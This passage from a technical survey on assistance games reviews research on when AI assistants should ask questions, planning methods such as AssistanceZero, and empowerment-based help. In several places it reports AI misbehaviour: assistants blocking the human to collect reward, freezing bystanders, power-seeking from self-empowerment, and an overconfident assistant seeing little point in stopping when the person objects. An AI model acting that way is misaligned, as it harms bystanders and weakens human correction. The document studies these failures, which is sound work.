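The first test used ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a user willing to read 250 words and write 125 per message.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
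|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.57 |
| Same method, but maximizing information | 6.9 | 0.52 | 8.1 | 0.57 |
| Asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Rewording the true answer | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

The scores are close together, so the main benefit is that REVOIR bothers the user less. When the user could correct it, REVOIR halved its questions, from 4.4 to 2.2, and relied on corrections for the rest. The other methods in the table that ask questions took more of the user's time than before.

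With ordinary reasoning, a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, had the opposite problem and asked too few questions. The experiment varied how much the model reasoned before each reply, over five levels from none to very high. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The model probably used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as it had interpreted it, rather than to check that interpretation.

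Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, asked nothing and listed the actors from every version of the film. These answers outscored all the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalize long answers. Covering every possibility is still a sensible alternative to asking when the user can easily skim the result, but a booking agent can't buy every ticket the user might want.

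In the second test, a robot in a simulated household made breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of the person's preferences that the robot satisfied. The ranges in the table cover both preference profiles the method had encountered before and new ones.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28–29% | 0 |
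| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| A policy fine-tuned for the task | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asking | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other people's profiles as examples | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knowing the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. The rule for when to ask explains only part of this, because an assistant can calculate the value of a question well only if its belief about the person's preferences is good. The version that achieved this tracked the probability of each preference separately. Without examples, a version that instead tracked a handful of complete profiles satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary reasoning with the same number of questions.

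The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. So REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that another answer would hardly improve the breakfast, not to spare the user. But the robot that knew the preferences did noticeably better. REVOIR may have underestimated the benefit of asking more because it looks only one question ahead, and some facts matter only in combination. In the ride-planning task of Tang and colleagues, learning about a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but an agent that knows everything except the limit could choose a route 14% longer than necessary.

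All the users in these tests were simulated. Nine people checked the conversations about factual questions. They agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the answer in 72 of 89 cases, and when they disagreed, they were usually more lenient. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess."

Relying on corrections could be riskier with real people, though. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 human operators. When an agent proposed a plan that wouldn't work, 43% of the operators' replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. An assistant that expects people to correct it the way simulated users do will overestimate how much it can learn by acting first.

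### Asking about what the person forgot to show

A person's demonstrations of a task can help a robot decide what to ask her. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She carefully keeps the mug away from the laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. A robot that assumes her demonstrations show everything she cares about may wrongly conclude that distance to people doesn't matter to her, and it will then use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

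Their method divides the features of the task into three groups and gives the robot a different prior for each:

| Features | In the example | Prior over how much they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | What the demonstrations suggest |
| Neglected | Distance to people | Flat, so the demonstrations have no influence |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple on the table | Concentrated near zero |

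The robot detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones. The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pair that should reduce its uncertainty the most. Almost all of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so it tends to choose pairs that differ in them. The prior fixes part of the problem with choosing questions by information alone, because the robot no longer wastes questions on the apple.

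The robot can also say what it is unsure about and ask her to focus on that. It then takes her answer to be about the neglected feature alone.

In two simulated scenes, the robot's movements scored 13.0% higher with the new prior than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated teacher had neglected both how close a utensil came to a person and whether it pointed at them. The robot did less well when it wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, because it threw away good evidence and had to ask for it again.

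Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions (with the new prior, with the explanations, with both and with neither). The prior and the explanations each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects (p = 0.002). With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), understood their purpose better (p = 0.026) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002). They didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions didn't significantly favor explanations. The researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, so the results don't include mistakes it might make in identifying them.

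One participant said she wasn't sure how much to prioritize the feature over the others. This uncertainty may matter, because in simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance fell as the questions went on. If the teacher considers only distance to people, her answers can't show how much closer to the laptop the robot should pass to stay farther from a person. This is the same problem as setting λ. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the teacher's attention as the robot resolves the neglected features, but they haven't tested this.

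### Asking for a description or for choices

Merker and colleagues' robot asks people to choose between options. Users of chat assistants more often describe what they want in words. Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 people and real money. Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and finally made choices in 13 new pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices, one from the person's earlier choices and one from the written instructions.

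| What the agent saw | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder pairs, or from the pairs designed to reveal Allais patterns, were enough to match the written instructions. The two easy choices did worse, which fits Laidlaw and Russell's result that close decisions reveal more. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%, so the agent used the data about as well as a specialist tool would.

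The written instructions seem to fall short because of how people write them. Claude could put someone's choices into words and lose almost nothing, but its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". An assistant could therefore ask the user for a couple of well-chosen decisions, write the description itself, and show it to the user to check.

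Choices gave better predictions than instructions for 46% of people, instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People couldn't tell which group they were in. Among those for whom the agent made a difference, 56% picked the better one to act for them, which isn't significantly more than half. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on users to know whether their choices or their instructions will give it better predictions.

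The two sources also conflict fairly often, with Claude's predictions from choices and from instructions differing in 25% of cases. When Claude was given both sources, its predictions matched the instructions in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4's did so in only 49% of the cases where its own predictions differed. The outcome when a user's words and past behavior disagree therefore depends partly on which model she uses, and such a conflict would be a good time to ask.

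Choices beat words by only three percentage points, and that result comes from lotteries, which people rarely have to describe. The figures are also match rates, so they don't measure how much harm the wrong predictions would have done. People can also use words to express preferences that a few choices wouldn't reveal. For example, a traveler can rule out overnight layovers in one sentence, even if none of her past trips involved one.

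### Noticing that there is something to ask

To calculate the value of a question, an assistant has to consider more than one thing the person might want. If it has already settled on one interpretation, no answer could change its decision, so every question appears to have no value.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) showed that models can easily miss when they don't know enough to tell what a person prefers. Suppose someone ranks pens first, then staples, paperclips and tape. We can't tell from her ranking whether she would rather have pens and tape or staples and paperclips, because we don't know how much more she likes pens than staples. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models longer rankings and similar choices between bundles. The models recognized only 0–20% of these choices as undecidable. They nearly always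 picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained more than 20.

The models rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Counting the answers that did as correct raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points. The models were almost always right on bundles that the ranking did settle. They were better at noticing that an item was missing from a ranking than at working out that a complete ranking wasn't enough to answer the question. The four models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than today's best.

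None of the simple fixes fully worked. Letting the models write code eliminated their mistakes with long lists, but they built the same assumption about bundles into their programs. Telling them not to make assumptions didn't work reliably. When the models had to infer a preference from a list of pairwise comparisons, offering "not enough information" as a possible answer made all four nearly perfect at spotting the questions that had no answer. But on questions that did have an answer, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 100% to 33%. An assistant with that tendency would keep asking the user about things she had already told it.

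Hosseini and colleagues count any definite answer to an unsettled question as an error. But for an assistant, an unsettled question matters only if different answers to it would lead to different actions. If the shop has run out of tape and pens, the assistant can buy the staples and paperclips without asking how much she likes pens. REVOIR applies this test in its first step by prompting the model for interpretations that would each require a different answer, so the model looks for other readings before deciding whether to ask. Nobody has yet tried this on bundles like these.

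## Computing the assistant's policy

The assistant has to choose an action based on its belief about what the person wants. In the office example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic because the game ends after the assistant's first action. In a longer game, the assistant also has to account for how each action affects what the person does next, which affects what the assistant learns and what it can do afterward.

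### Two players as one decision-maker

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The computing time can grow as the exponential of an exponential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided much of this work by using the fact that, in an assistance game, the human sees everything and the assistant sees everything except θ.

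The computation uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.45, and otherwise make one of each". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator uses the action she takes to update its belief about θ.

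The coordinator is a single decision-maker that can't see part of the situation, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and preference. Any pair of policies in the original game matches a coordinator policy that earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP gives the best pair.

It also follows that the assistant doesn't need to remember the history of the game, since there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's choice depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the assistant watches her make two paperclips and then two staples. It again gives each value a 50% probability, so it can treat her exactly as it would treat someone it had never observed.

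The POMDP is still hard to solve because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. If θ can take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the human has three actions, there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible rules. With steps of 0.05, there are about 10 billion. In general, the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options at every step, so each extra value of θ multiplies this number by |A_H|.

Most of these rules are absurd, such as making paperclips only when θ is exactly 0.3. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to skip them. A Bellman update, the basic step of planning backward from the end of a task, calculates the value of an action from the values of the situations it could lead to. In the paper's version, the planner first fixes a plan for the assistant, including how it will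 respond to each thing the human might do. Since the human knows θ, the planner can then calculate her best action for each θ directly.

Suppose the office assistant plans to make more of whatever she makes. If θ is 0.5, making two of a kind leads to a total worth 46 to her, and making one of each leads to a total worth 51, so she makes one of each. The assistant has only 27 such plans (three possible responses to each of her three actions), and the planner can find her best action for all 11 values of θ under every plan by calculating 891 numbers. The planner can skip her other rules without missing the best pair of policies, because her policy in that pair must be her best response to the assistant's.

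Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking task with two ingredients, in which only the human knows the recipe:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The new update also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on how good her options are, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational person. Both methods still slowed down much more when Malik and colleagues added ingredients than when they added recipes, because a plan needs a response to every action she could take. With 20 human actions and 20 possible responses, there are about 10²⁶ plans for a single exchange.

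### The best pair and the best response

An optimal pair of policies includes one for the human, which she may not follow. In one of Malik and colleagues' kitchens, she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Under the optimal pair, the robot starts with the meat, which both dishes need. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes her turn, but if she added bread, the robot couldn't tell which dish she wanted.

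When the simulated human followed this kind of policy, the robot always made the right dish. When she acted as though she were alone and the robot expected that, they failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also tested robots trained for the optimal pair of policies with humans who didn't follow the human policy in that pair. With four recipes, these robots succeeded more than 90% of the time with a human who taught, even if she made mistakes. With a human who acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did.

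The alternative is to compute the assistant's *best response* to a fixed model of the human, meaning the policy that earns the most reward alongside that model. This problem is also a POMDP, but its only actions are the assistant's.

The value of the optimal pair is the most the players could earn if they agreed on everything before she learned θ. A best response is what the assistant should do with a particular kind of person, and it's only as good as the model of that person. In the office, the players earn 69.3 on average with the optimal pair, compared with 69.0 when she acts as though she were alone.

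### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues took the best-response approach in their Minecraft building game, where only the human sees the blueprint of the house. The human and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant can't store a probability for each one.

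The reward depends on the edit distance d, the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current structure s into the house θ:

reward = d(before the actions) − d(after the actions)

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper's formula swaps the two terms, which would reward mistakes.) An action with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the assistant gains on average by building only when it is more than 50% sure that the action is correct.

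The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. With a simulated human, the PPO assistant built 0% of the house, and the human placed or broke 203 blocks, compared with 200 when working alone.

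Laidlaw and colleagues think the algorithm failed because it had to use a very noisy signal to learn both what the house looks like and how to help build it. An untrained assistant nearly always places the wrong block and loses points, so it learns to stop building before it has learned to predict houses. The reward also includes whatever the human earns or loses in the same step, which the assistant barely controls. Even a sensible action with a 60% chance of being right loses a point 40% of the time.

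Several changes helped a little. The best PPO assistant had no memory of earlier steps, was rewarded only for its own actions, and got an extra training signal for placing correct blocks. It built 7% of the house and saved the human nine actions. But an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it could gain reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

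### How AssistanceZero plans

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out exactly what position follows from a move, because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or how much reward an action will earn, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

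| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How promising each assistant action is | The actions that the search favored |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward the players went on to earn |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location | The true house, which is available during training |
| Human action | The probability of each thing the human might do next | What the simulated human did |

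The goal head replaces the list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each location. These probabilities can't express that the walls are either all stone or all wood, but the search can score a single action without that information. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that location.

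To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. It picks an action for itself, favoring those that have done well in earlier simulations or that the policy head recommends, and giving some weight to those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predictions of the human-action head and works out the state that follows.
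3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. It then updates its estimates for all the actions that led there.

After many simulations, the assistant favors the action that the search tried most often. The network makes new predictions after each simulated human action, so the search can find that waiting to see what the person builds may be better than guessing now.

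With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut her actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when she worked alone. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the policy head. The search is therefore useful mainly for training, and a trained assistant can act quickly without it.

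The assistant needs memory because the history of the game is its only evidence about the blueprint. In a smaller test, an assistant without memory was no help at all. The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier predictions raised the share of the house that the assistant built from 18% to 25%.

### Eight models of the human

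These results depend on how the human is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the reward. Three were trained to imitate five people, using recordings of 18 house-building sessions, half of which included an expert helper. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds a search for actions that earn more reward. The prediction error in the table is lower when a model gave more probability to the actions of people building alone.

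| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximizing, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, from people alone | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, from people with a helper | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, from both | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, from people alone | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
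| piKL, from people with a helper | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, from both | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models build far too fast and predict people's actions badly. The imitation models predict single actions best, but their small errors accumulate over a session, so they build too slowly. The piKL models predict slightly less well than the imitation models but build at about the speed of real people.

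The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants. The reward-maximizing models generally produced the worst, although one of them, the PPO model, approximates Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in this field. As Milli and Dragan found for inference, the model that best predicts the next action isn't necessarily the best one for building an assistant.

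With the piKL model trained on all the recordings, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict what a human would do next, much as a code-completion tool does, cut them only to 240. Fine-tuning that assistant to imitate the expert helper brought no improvement, and the human still took 241 actions.

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in varying orders. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Their helpfulness ratings, mentioned earlier, put it closer to the expert than to the imitation-trained assistant. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or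 two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of assistance games over imitation, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The task was also unusually favorable because the participants could see the blueprint as a transparent overlay, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the reward measured exactly that.

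### What two learners can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests but has no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) presents a pair of learning procedures with a guarantee that applies when the players repeat a game for T rounds, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each. The assistant also sees the reward, unlike in the original game, but this doesn't reveal what the human will want next, because θ can change every round.

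The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that in hindsight would have earned the most reward over all T rounds. The players try to match a fraction α of that reward, where α is the 1 − 1/e (about 63%) mentioned earlier.

We can see where this number comes from by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each entry pairs something the human can do with the assistant's response, and the human picks the entry that best suits her θ. If every θ is equally likely, an office menu with the single entry "two staples, then 90 staples" is worth 46 on average. Adding "one of each, then 50 of each" raises the average by about 14. But if the menu already includes "two paperclips, then 90 paperclips" as well, the same addition raises it by only 0.27. The more entries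 a menu has, the less a new one adds, a property called submodularity.

It guarantees that adding the most useful entry each time works fairly well. If the best menu has k entries, at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current menu and the best one. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the additions close at least 63% of it. This argument assumes that any k entries can be combined. An assistant can have only one response to each human action, so some entries can't be combined, but more elaborate algorithms achieve the same 63%.

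No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The limit applies even if one planner chooses both players' policies, so it comes from the difficulty of searching the menus, not from the players' difficulty in understanding each other.

To coordinate, the human runs a planning algorithm for both players and plays her own part, while the assistant learns from the rewards how to respond to her. The assistant has to relearn how to respond whenever she changes her policy, so the algorithms have her change it rarely and have the assistant adapt quickly. When regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. With a shared code, regret grows as √T, and halving the average takes only four times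 as many. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

The guarantee can be weak. The best pair in the office earns about 69.3, and 63% of that is 43.8, which is less than the 51.5 they would earn if the assistant ignored the human and always made 50 of each. The algorithms may do much better, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* doesn't show how much better. It also assumes that nothing the assistant does affects what the human wants later, so the results don't cover someone who stops wanting staples because she now has too many.

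### When one exchange is enough

Some games are much easier than the worst case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, turns its result about a single round of teaching into a fast method. The method starts from a literal assistant and works out how the human would teach it:

1. For each goal, calculate how she would act if she were alone.
2. For each of her actions, calculate what the literal assistant would conclude and how it would respond.
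3. For each goal, find the actions that would work best for her with that assistant.
4. Check that no action is best for two different goals, and that none of these actions sacrifices any reward compared with a team in which the assistant knew the goal all along.

If the check succeeds, the game is *action-separable*, and the assistant can read her goal from her action and help with it. The resulting pair of policies is exactly optimal, because it earns as much as a team that knows the goal, and no pair can earn more than that. If the check fails, the method doesn't apply. Computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, about the same as planning with a known goal.

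The condition is hard to meet because it allows no more goals than actions. The office game could have at most three values of θ, even if the person gave up nothing by signalling. In the Minecraft game, the person would have to distinguish between 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with some 20,000 actions.

The signal can also be fragile. In the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a literal robot that starts out 80% sure of the wrong shape will build it whatever the person does, so she has no reason to prefer one move over the other. The method avoids this by having her imagine a robot that sometimes errs, and errs more often when it is less sure, which makes one move slightly better for her. A perfectly rational person acts on any advantage, but a real person might not notice this one. The more reliable she imagines the robot to be, the smaller the advantage gets, and the fewer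 mistakes she can make before the signal becomes unclear.

### Helping without working out the goal

Every method so far needs some representation of what the person might want. Another approach is to give her more control over what happens and let her decide how to use it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, described an assistant that removes obstacles so that a person can reach her goal herself. They tested it with real people and acknowledged that it couldn't beat an assistant that knew the goal.

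The usual measure of control is *empowerment*, which is high when a person's actions strongly affect what happens later. Formally, it is the mutual information between her actions and later states, or how much knowing her actions helps to predict those states. If she is equally likely to walk in any of four directions and each leads to a different place, her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block her on every side, it is zero.

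Empowerment originally meant the most influence a person could have if she chose her actions to maximize it. Assistants usually maximize *effective empowerment*, the influence she has when she behaves as she actually does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) estimate it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by training a model to recognize which future states follow from which situations, both with and without knowing her action. The difference between the two results shows how much her action mattered, and the assistant uses reinforcement learning to make that difference large.

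In Overcooked, the cooking game, their assistant outscored the alternatives with a simulated human:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the reward did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results therefore show that empowerment can work, but they give little evidence of how it compares with good inference.

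Myers and colleagues also proved that higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of people's average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that they could eventually reach any state, that their rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead.

Preferences in the office example aren't spread like that. Suppose the human makes each of her three choices equally often. If the assistant follows her lead, each choice leads to a different final stock, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant ignores her and always makes 50 of each, the final stock is 52 staples and 50 paperclips, 51 of each, or 50 staples and 52 paperclips. These are still three different outcomes, so her empowerment is also 1.58 bits. The two values are equal because mutual information measures whether she can change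 the outcome, not whether the change matters to her.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. When a programmer writes code that anyone could have predicted, she has little influence on how the program turns out. Their method takes existing programs, uses a language model to find the longest continuation that is still predictable, and trains the assistant to write that much and stop. The programmer takes over where there is a real choice to make. The method needs no ratings from people and no guess about what the program is for, although the language model's estimate of what is predictable plays much the same role as a prior.

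In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one limited to short suggestions (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the ordinary one made 333. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ a good deal from everyday software.

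### Whose control, and at whose expense

Maximizing someone's options can conflict with what she wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The child will leave them with fewer vacation options, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. The researchers also note that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and use the same method to reduce a political opponent's control. Ellis and colleagues add that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent.

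Giving the user more control can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table shows, for each type of assistant, how often this happened in 100 random layouts.

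| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and one stayed on the square she was trying to reach. Others did harm by not acting. When a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant didn't move the box, because freeing her didn't help the user.

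The assistants that inferred a goal did at least as much harm as the empowering assistant in every row, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment. When they could freeze the bystander, they did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that this prevented movements that got in the way of the user's goal. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

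Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they found no principled way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each one can take.

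## When the assistant's model of the human is wrong

The assistant uses its model of the human to infer what a person wants from what she does. If the model is wrong, the assistant can watch her closely, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident in the wrong preference. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because Bayes' rule produces a posterior from any likelihood.

### Assuming she makes fewer mistakes than she does

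Suppose again that θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the assistant sees the person in the office make two paperclips. Her true β is 1, but the assistant assumes it is 5. Two paperclips are worth 1.6 to her if θ is 0.8 and 0.4 if it is 0.2, so the odds that θ is 0.8 become exp(β × 1.2).

| | With the true β of 1 | With the assumed β of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that θ = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.998 |
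| Best action | 90 paperclips | 90 paperclips |
| Chance that she prefers staples | 23% | 0.2% |
| Value of a question that would reveal θ | 12.5 | 0.1 |

Making the wrong item loses her 54, so asking her is worth 54 times the chance that she prefers staples. The assistant should ask even if the question lowers her payoff by 1. But it thinks the answer is worth only 0.1, so it doesn't ask, and she is 11.5 worse off on average. Someone checking only whether the assistant chose the best action given its evidence would find nothing wrong. Because the assistant puts so little value on learning what she prefers, it would also see little point in stopping if she objected.

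The opposite mistake does less harm here. If her β is 5 and the assistant assumes 1, it asks an unnecessary question, and she loses 0.9. When asking loses her little, it is safer to assume too many mistakes than too few. But if the assistant can't ask, assuming a β that is much too low also does harm. With an assumed β of 0.1, two paperclips raise the probability of θ = 0.8 only to 53%, so the assistant makes 50 of each. If her true β is 5, she gets 50 when she could have had nearly 72.

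Assuming too high a β can also change what the assistant makes. In the earlier case where it starts out 90% sure that she prefers staples, it should still make staples after seeing two paperclips. If it assumes a β of 5, the probability of θ = 0.8 rises to 98% and it makes paperclips, which are worth about 25 less to her on average.

When the assistant overestimates β, the person more often makes choices it expected to be rare. A person with θ = 0.8 makes two staples about once in 400 tries if β = 5, and about once in six if β = 1. Over ten rounds, the person with β = 1 has an 83% chance of doing so at least once. An assistant that treats β as unknown can learn from this that the person makes more mistakes than it expected. It can do so because θ has only two possible values here. If θ could be anything from 0 to 1, a weaker preference with a higher β could fit the same behavior.

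Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economic models of repeated choice assume the person always picks what is best for her, for reasons the observer can only partly see. A low β then means that the reasons the observer can't see strongly affect her choices, not that she is careless. If someone who usually makes paperclips makes staples today, she may have slipped, or she may have a thick report to bind. Both interpretations predict the same frequencies, but only the first gives the assistant a reason to keep making paperclips.

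### Options she didn't have

The preferences an action reveals also depend on what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

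Suppose the paperclip machine in the office has jammed, so her only option is to make two staples. The assistant doesn't know this. With β = 1, it lowers the probability of θ = 0.8 from 50% to 23% and makes 90 staples. Because she had no choice, it should have learned nothing about her preference and made 50 paperclips and 50 staples. Compared with that, she loses 32 if she prefers paperclips and gains 22 if she prefers staples, for an average loss of 5.

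Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with a simulated person who showed a robot a path across a grid containing lava and a goal. The robot had to infer how she felt about lava and about each extra step. She chose the best path from one set, but the robot assumed she had chosen from a different set. The table shows how much worse this robot did than one that knew her real options, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 2. Each row covers 24 cases.

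| Options the robot thought she had | Was the best path open to her? | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real ones | Yes | 0.04 | – |
| All of her real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.04 | – |
| Some of her real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| All of her real ones, plus others | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
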